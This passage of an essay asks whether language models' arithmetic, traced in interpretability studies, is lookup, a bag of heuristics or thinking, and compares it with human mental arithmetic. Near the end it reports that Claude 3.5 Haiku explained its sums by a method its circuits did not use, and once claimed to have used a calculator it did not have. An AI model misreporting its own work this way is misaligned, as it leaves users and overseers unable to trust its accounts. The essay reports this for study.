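| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic more than anything else except recitation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, down to "20 + 80 + 160", but answered 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of test questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

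The tasks in the last two rows of the table differ in length, so their percentages don't show that arithmetic is much less like recitation than like recalling facts. One recitation test required the last eight tokens of a famous quotation, and the edited model completed 16% of the quotations. That is roughly what it would score if it got each successive token right 80% of the time, since 0.8⁸ is about 0.17. The answer to a two-digit sum is much shorter, so the edit may have reduced accuracy per token about as much in arithmetic as in the quotations.

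This is the strongest evidence for a table, but it has another explanation. The edit removes whatever the model uses for only a few texts, and a precise procedure for adding numbers could be as specialized as a memorized sum. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and mention Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix as the kind of delicate structure the edit might have damaged. Their results on facts suggest a way to find out. After the edit, the model recalled common facts, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as before, while its accuracy on rarer ones, such as the heads of companies, fell by up to 78%. If the model memorized sums one by one, the edit should likewise harm common sums less than rare ones of the same size, whereas damage to a shared procedure should affect both about equally.

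### Nearer to a table or further from it

All these mechanisms contain tables of some kind, so it makes more sense to ask how far each one is from a store of whole answers. Intermediate results are one sign of distance, since a lookup table goes straight from the question to the answer. Llama 3.1 8B reaches 14 before it reaches "February". According to the UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a small model that succeeded at multiplication also had an intermediate step. Without being programmed to do so, it combined pairs of digits with a Minkowski sum, a geometric operation that adds each point of one set to each point of another.

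Reuse is another sign that Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't just looking up a stored answer to 36 + 59. A stored answer would help only with that sum, but the model's "6 plus 9" feature also helps it predict the year of a journal volume.

Correct answers to unseen sums would be the most direct evidence against a lookup table, but only the small networks clearly provide it, because their researchers know which sums they left out of training. Llama's training text probably contains most two-digit sums. Language models also add twenty-digit numbers that they can't have seen before, but they write those answers over many passes, so their success may depend more on how they combine small results than on how they compute each one.

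The remaining evidence comes from interventions. Changing one entry in a lookup table changes one answer, and the other entries don't help predict the new one. If a model calculates, changing an intermediate value should change the answer predictably, as when resetting Llama's angles moved the answer from July to June. Resetting angles in Gemma 4 12B and swapping carries in Olmo mostly failed to produce the intended answers. The case against a lookup table is therefore weaker for these two models than for Llama, but the failures don't show that either model uses one, because the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the model's state.

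## Does an ensemble of heuristics count as thinking?

A mechanism can be more than a lookup table and still fall short of thought. It is hard to say how far short, because the people who argue about heuristics in language models don't share a definition of thinking. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than somebody else. Others write about understanding, or about having a model of the world. It also matters whether we are asking about a single act, such as working out 36 + 59, or about the whole system that performs it.

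### Rules in place of a world model

Much of the case against counting an ensemble of heuristics as thinking comes from Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she contrasts "bags of heuristics" with abstract world models. World models, in her sense, are compressed, take little work to use, and capture causes rather than a large set of statistical associations. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, is an example because it makes questions about the planets' positions easy to answer.

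Her main example is Othello-GPT. She accepts that it tracks the board and uses that information, after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove some of the evidence. But she doubts that this tracking is abstract, because the model's many local rules fit only the standard board. A player who knew only those rules could not easily switch to a ten-by-ten board. She thinks similar collections of rules probably underlie language models' imperfect arithmetic, and that they fail when a situation is new enough.

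Mitchell concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models is missing, but she doesn't quite deny that the models think. She grants that people probably use a mix of world models and heuristics too. The difference, she guesses, is that people have limited working memory, speed and energy, so we can't learn enormous numbers of specific rules and have to find more general ones.

The headline of Mims's 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’*, gives a blunter verdict, ending "and It's Barely Thinking at All". Mims draws on Mitchell and on an experiment by Keyon Vafa of Harvard University. Vafa and his colleagues trained a network on millions of turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. It gave usable directions between any two points with 99% accuracy, but the street map it had inferred included routes that jumped over Central Park. When the researchers blocked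 1% of the roads, its performance fell sharply. A person who had memorized far fewer routes might still find a way around a few closed roads.

Arithmetic rules are a weaker example of the same problem. Mims reports that some models learn separate rules for multiplying numbers in different ranges, such as 200 to 210. That fits the range neurons in Llama, but a neuron for even results works in every range. Many of the arithmetic rules are also true, even if narrow, unlike the shortcuts that gave heuristics a bad reputation. Two even numbers, for example, always have an even sum. *Jagged Intelligence*, a later essay by Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes a network that judged photographs of skin lesions partly by whether they contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in pictures of malignant ones, even though a ruler has no bearing on cancer.

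The same essay includes a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to problems, every model they tested did substantially worse. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis is doing the wrong calculation, even if its arithmetic is correct. Mitchell's examples of uneven performance are therefore better evidence about comprehension than about the circuits that add.

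### Principles buried among shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz give a more favourable answer. They start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels of it:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of one thing, such as a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and the words "the colored bridge in SF".
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such concepts into facts and keeps the facts up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
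- **Principled understanding** replaces many separately memorized facts with a compact procedure that unifies them.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is the small network that adds by rotation. They argue that its circuit meets, in functional terms, the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. The circuit relies on true trigonometric identities, brings many facts under one principle, and gets new cases right.

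Beckmann and Queloz use the example to answer critics such as Mitchell. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which applies what someone has already learned, from fluid intelligence, which solves new kinds of problem. A circuit that stops changing when training ends can provide only the crystallized kind, but they still count that as a form of understanding. They mention ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, as a test of fluid intelligence, and say it is typically hard for language models.

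*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 on the second version of the ARC-AGI test. Later reasoning models have scored far higher, which makes it hard to maintain that language models can only apply old principles. But these models can reason in writing before they answer, so their scores don't show that a single pass through a network can discover a new principle.

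Beckmann and Queloz's own reservation is that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorized text to principled circuits, that run in parallel with little central control. These mechanisms vary greatly in reliability, and all of them can influence the output, so good circuits can be outweighed by others. For example, researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content outweigh it. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that all apples are fruits.

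Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too, but think people can also override them and strive to explain more with fewer principles. In their view, this striving is what ultimately earns trust, and language models lack it.

They have a good point about trust, because a correct answer doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it. But arithmetic may not divide into principles and shortcuts the way they suggest. They cite the same four studies of addition, including those by Nikankin and colleagues and by Kantamneni and Tegmark, first as evidence that real language models contain circuits like the one in the small network, and then as evidence that addition relies on a "bag of tricks". If the rules and the circles are one mechanism, both descriptions may be accurate, but then the same neurons count both as a unifying principle and as a set of shortcuts.

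The drive for parsimony is also hard to define. Beckmann and Queloz count it in the small network's favour that weight decay pushed it towards a simple solution, but the researchers chose to use weight decay, so the drive didn't come from the network itself. Mitchell similarly guesses that people's abstractions come from limits, which we didn't choose either. If outside pressure is enough for people to meet the condition, a language model under enough pressure to be compact could meet it too.

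### Enough rules, suitably combined

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name Sodium, gives the most optimistic answer. Sodium defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. Sodium argues that networks generalize by combining heuristics in ways they didn't encounter in training, and that even search and planning consist of heuristics working together. The full title adds that a bag of heuristics is also "all you need", meaning that enough heuristics, with ways to combine them, would produce human-level AI and more. Sodium is less confident about this claim, but argues that larger models seem to learn more heuristics and are also more capable, so nobody can currently say where the limit is.

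The argument depends heavily on this definition, which includes any logical operation, arithmetic or lookup, and allows later layers to use the results of earlier ones. An electronic circuit that adds numbers exactly would also be a bag of heuristics, because it is made of such operations. This is much broader than the unordered bag that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and it removes the contrast with algorithms that made their finding interesting.

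Sodium concedes that a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce anything, which makes some versions of the hypothesis unfalsifiable. The more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics, of which there might be between a thousand and a million in each pass through a network. A reader objected in the comments that understanding the pieces doesn't mean understanding the whole, since a computer is hard to understand even though it is built from simple logic gates. The reader suggested that the hypothesis would make real predictions if it set limits, such as each heuristic depending on fewer than five others in earlier layers. Sodium preferred to do more experiments first.

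Another reader brought up tests of GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". GPT-4 was unusually good at shifts of 13, which are by far the most common, perhaps because it had learned special rules for them. But it was also better at short shifts than their frequency would explain, as if it moved the letters one place at a time and sometimes made a mistake. Sodium replied that the model might have a heuristic for moving a letter by one place and be able to repeat it only a limited number of times. That would explain the results, but most people would call repeating a simple step until it produces the answer an algorithm, even if it is unreliable.

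A better argument for the optimistic answer, independent of Sodium's definition, is that different problems have different regularities, and probably no single method can exploit them all in a reasonable time. An intelligent system might then need a long list of special methods with no simple core, and human intelligence could be such a list. Quanta Magazine makes a related point, calling heuristics "hardly worthless" given how many of them a model with trillions of parameters can hold. Arithmetic fits this argument poorly, though, because one short procedure works for every sum.

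### What Block's argument leaves open

Block's example is a machine that only retrieves stored replies, so people who deny that heuristics amount to thinking can't simply adopt his conclusion. He also warns against dismissing a mind because it works differently from ours. His Martians, for example, might apply rules of inference directly to English sentences, while we first translate the sentences into a more logical language, or the other way round. By that standard, adding with remainders and circles instead of columns doesn't rule out thinking.

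But Block doesn't think that everything more complicated than retrieval is intelligent. He imagines a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It has no stored conversations to run out of, and it might keep up a conversation for a decade. Block still suspects that it has no intelligence, because when you do philosophy, it only computes particle paths to mimic you. He has the same doubt about a machine that works out your replies from a complete theory of your psychology. He calls these machines only "arguably" unintelligent, and admits that this part of his case is incomplete.

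The examples matter because language models learn by predicting text that people have written. A model that arrived at 95 by working out what a person would write after "36 + 59 =" would resemble Block's second machine. The experiments on Llama and Claude suggest that these models add more directly, because the neurons and features researchers found represent properties of the numbers, such as their size and last digit, rather than properties of a person adding them.

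Block's remarks on the "richness" that Blockhead lacks are more favourable to Mitchell. He suggests that this richness may have to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. A neuron that detects even sums is general in a small way, but it hardly applies a principle of problem solving. But nobody would expect to find such principles in the part of a person's brain that answers 3 + 4 either.

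### How people add

Human arithmetic is a useful test of the view that an ensemble of heuristics doesn't count as thinking, because a criterion that rules out people must be too strict. Psychologists have known for decades that people get slower and make more mistakes as the numbers in a problem get larger. *The arithmetic problem size effect in children* describes this as one of the most robust findings in the field.

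Young children seemed to add by counting. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts a classic study by Groen and Parkman, who timed first graders on sums of single digits. The smaller of the two numbers best predicted how long a child took. Groen and Parkman concluded that the children started from the larger number and counted up, at about 410 milliseconds per step, so 6 + 3 would take about 0.4 seconds longer than 6 + 2. In adults the difference was only 20 milliseconds per step. That seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults retrieve the answers from memory.

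According to *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, at least half of children still count explicitly on small sums up to the age of nine, and after ten most report that they retrieve the answers. The usual explanation is that working out a sum many times links its numbers to the answer in memory. If so, an adult who answers 3 + 4 is retrieving a stored result, as a lookup table does.

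Averages can hide a mixture of methods, as the psychologist Robert Siegler showed in a 1987 study of children's addition. Taken together, the children's solution times fitted the theory that they always counted up from the larger number. But when Siegler asked them after each sum how they had solved it, they reported using that method for little more than a third of the sums. For the others, they remembered the answer, counted from one, guessed, or split the sum into easier ones. In a model Siegler had developed with Jeff Shrager, a child gives a remembered answer if the memory is strong enough and otherwise falls back on a slower method. Averaged results from a neural network could likewise make several methods look like one algorithm.

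Even the claim that adults retrieve small sums from memory is disputed. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue that adults may still count when both numbers are between 1 and 4, but too quickly to notice. They cite an earlier experiment they ran with Uittenhove, in which adults added 1 to another number. Response times rose by 28 milliseconds for each increase of 1 in that number up to 4, but by only 7 milliseconds when it was larger. Outside the range of very small numbers, size had no effect on response times for sums totaling 7 to 10. Thevenot and Barrouillet suggest that people rapidly scan a mental number line, and that this works only up to about 4 because attention can't hold more items at once.

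Chen and Campbell, who defend retrieval, see less of a break at 4. They exclude sums with totals of 9 and 10, which they think people remember unusually well. Thevenot and Barrouillet object that the data don't justify the exclusion, and that Campbell's theory of interference between memories would predict an effect of size on the larger sums too. After decades of research, psychologists still disagree about whether an adult remembers the answer to 2 + 3 or computes it.

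When adults add larger numbers, their speed depends on how the numbers relate to multiples of ten. *Decade effects in mental addition* analysed 3,128 timed additions by people adding up lists. They were quick when a number brought the running total to a multiple of ten, as in 27 + 3, and quickest on the next addition, such as 30 + 8. The size of the numbers being added may explain some of this, because larger numbers are more likely to reach or cross the next ten.

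Using shortcuts need not be a defect. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that a simple heuristic can be rational if it suits the situation. In 1996 he and Daniel Goldstein published simulations of people judging which of two German cities is larger. One rule, "take the best", checks clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, in order of reliability and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. The rule did at least as well as methods, including multiple regression, that weighed all the clues.

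Gigerenzer's argument applies only partly to language models. Someone with patchy knowledge of German cities can at best make a good guess, while every sum has an exact answer. His rules also succeed by ignoring most of the information, whereas Llama combines the contributions of many neurons. His argument gives us reason to doubt that heuristics are inherently irrational, but it doesn't justify using them for addition.

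### Explaining one's own method

Those who say an ensemble of heuristics doesn't count as thinking can accept all this and reply that people can state their methods, check them, and abandon a shortcut that fails. An adult who knows 6 + 9 by heart can still count it out if somebody doubts the answer.

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 tested whether the model could state its method. They asked for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got there, it described column addition, saying it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). But when the researchers traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Claude's explanation was right that the 6 and the 9 were important, but nothing in the trace matched carrying a 1 into the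 tens.

According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to describe carrying by imitating the many descriptions in its training text. It developed the circuit that adds because the circuit helped it predict numbers. Nothing in this process forces the model to base its explanations on that circuit.

Claude's written reasoning sometimes does reflect its calculations. In another test, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it did compute the square root of 64 to find it. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it apparently guessed and claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have.

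People's reports also vary in accuracy. The children in Siegler's study seem to have described their methods fairly well, because the smaller number predicted their times much better on the sums where they said they had counted up from the larger one. But if Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, adults who say they remember 2 + 3 are mistaken. Outside arithmetic, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but didn't mention its position when they explained their choice. Like Claude, they gave a plausible reason for something they couldn't observe.

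Inaccurate self-reports therefore can't be enough to rule out thinking. A better criterion is the ability to check and override a shortcut. A language model has no opportunity to reconsider in a single pass, but when it writes out its steps, it can use a slower method and read over the result. In Mohsenvand's tests, the three strongest models could write out their steps and got every sum of up to 100 digits right, which the one-pass mechanisms in Llama or GPT-J could not do. Beckmann and Queloz's complaint about missing central control therefore applies more to a single pass than to a model that reasons in writing. A model may still fail to notice when its quick answer needs checking, and Mitchell's evidence of uneven performance is most relevant to that problem.

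### A child, a lightning calculator and a pocket calculator

A child might learn the addition table as a song, up to 9 + 9, without knowing that 3 + 4 has anything to do with three apples and four apples. The child's correct answers wouldn't come from thinking about addition, but the child can obviously think. Block makes a similar point about someone with an extraordinary memory who recites brilliant philosophical replies that other people wrote. The philosophy isn't the reciter's own, but if the reciter wants to seem clever and believes that memorizing will help, those are already thoughts. Evidence that an answer was retrieved can show that it involved no thinking, but not that whoever gave it can't think.

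A person who does large sums quickly in her head might rely on hundreds of tricks. To multiply 47 by 25, she divides 47 by 4 and multiplies by 100, which gives 1,175. To multiply 98 by 102, she subtracts 4 from 10,000. Suppose that she picks a trick at a glance and can't always say afterwards which one she used. Her collection needs many more rules than long multiplication and is close to a bag of heuristics, but hardly anyone would deny that she is thinking. A critic might answer that she understands why her tricks work, or could find out. In that case, her further understanding makes the difference, and she doesn't need to replace the tricks with an algorithm to count as thinking.

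A pocket calculator does arithmetic only by algorithm, and it gets every sum that fits on its display right. Its method fits the definition of an algorithm better than Llama's or a tired accountant's does, yet nobody concludes that it thinks. Accuracy is not a good sign of thought either. In a passage that Block quotes, Turing remarks that a person pretending to be a machine would be easy to catch, because people are so slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.

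Having an algorithm is therefore not enough for thinking, though it could still be necessary. Even so, the calculator undermines the simple argument that Llama can't be thinking because it lacks a proper algorithm for addition. Anyone who says an algorithm is necessary also has to explain why the adult who remembers 3 + 4 and the lightning calculator aren't counterexamples.

The natural explanation is that these people can also recognise when a problem calls for addition, use the result for some further purpose, and notice when it can't be right. A pocket calculator does none of this, but Claude 3.5 Haiku does some of it, since it uses its addition features to work out when a journal volume appeared. These abilities depend on parts of the system other than the neurons that add, so those neurons may be the wrong place to look for thinking, whether they follow rules or rotate points on circles.
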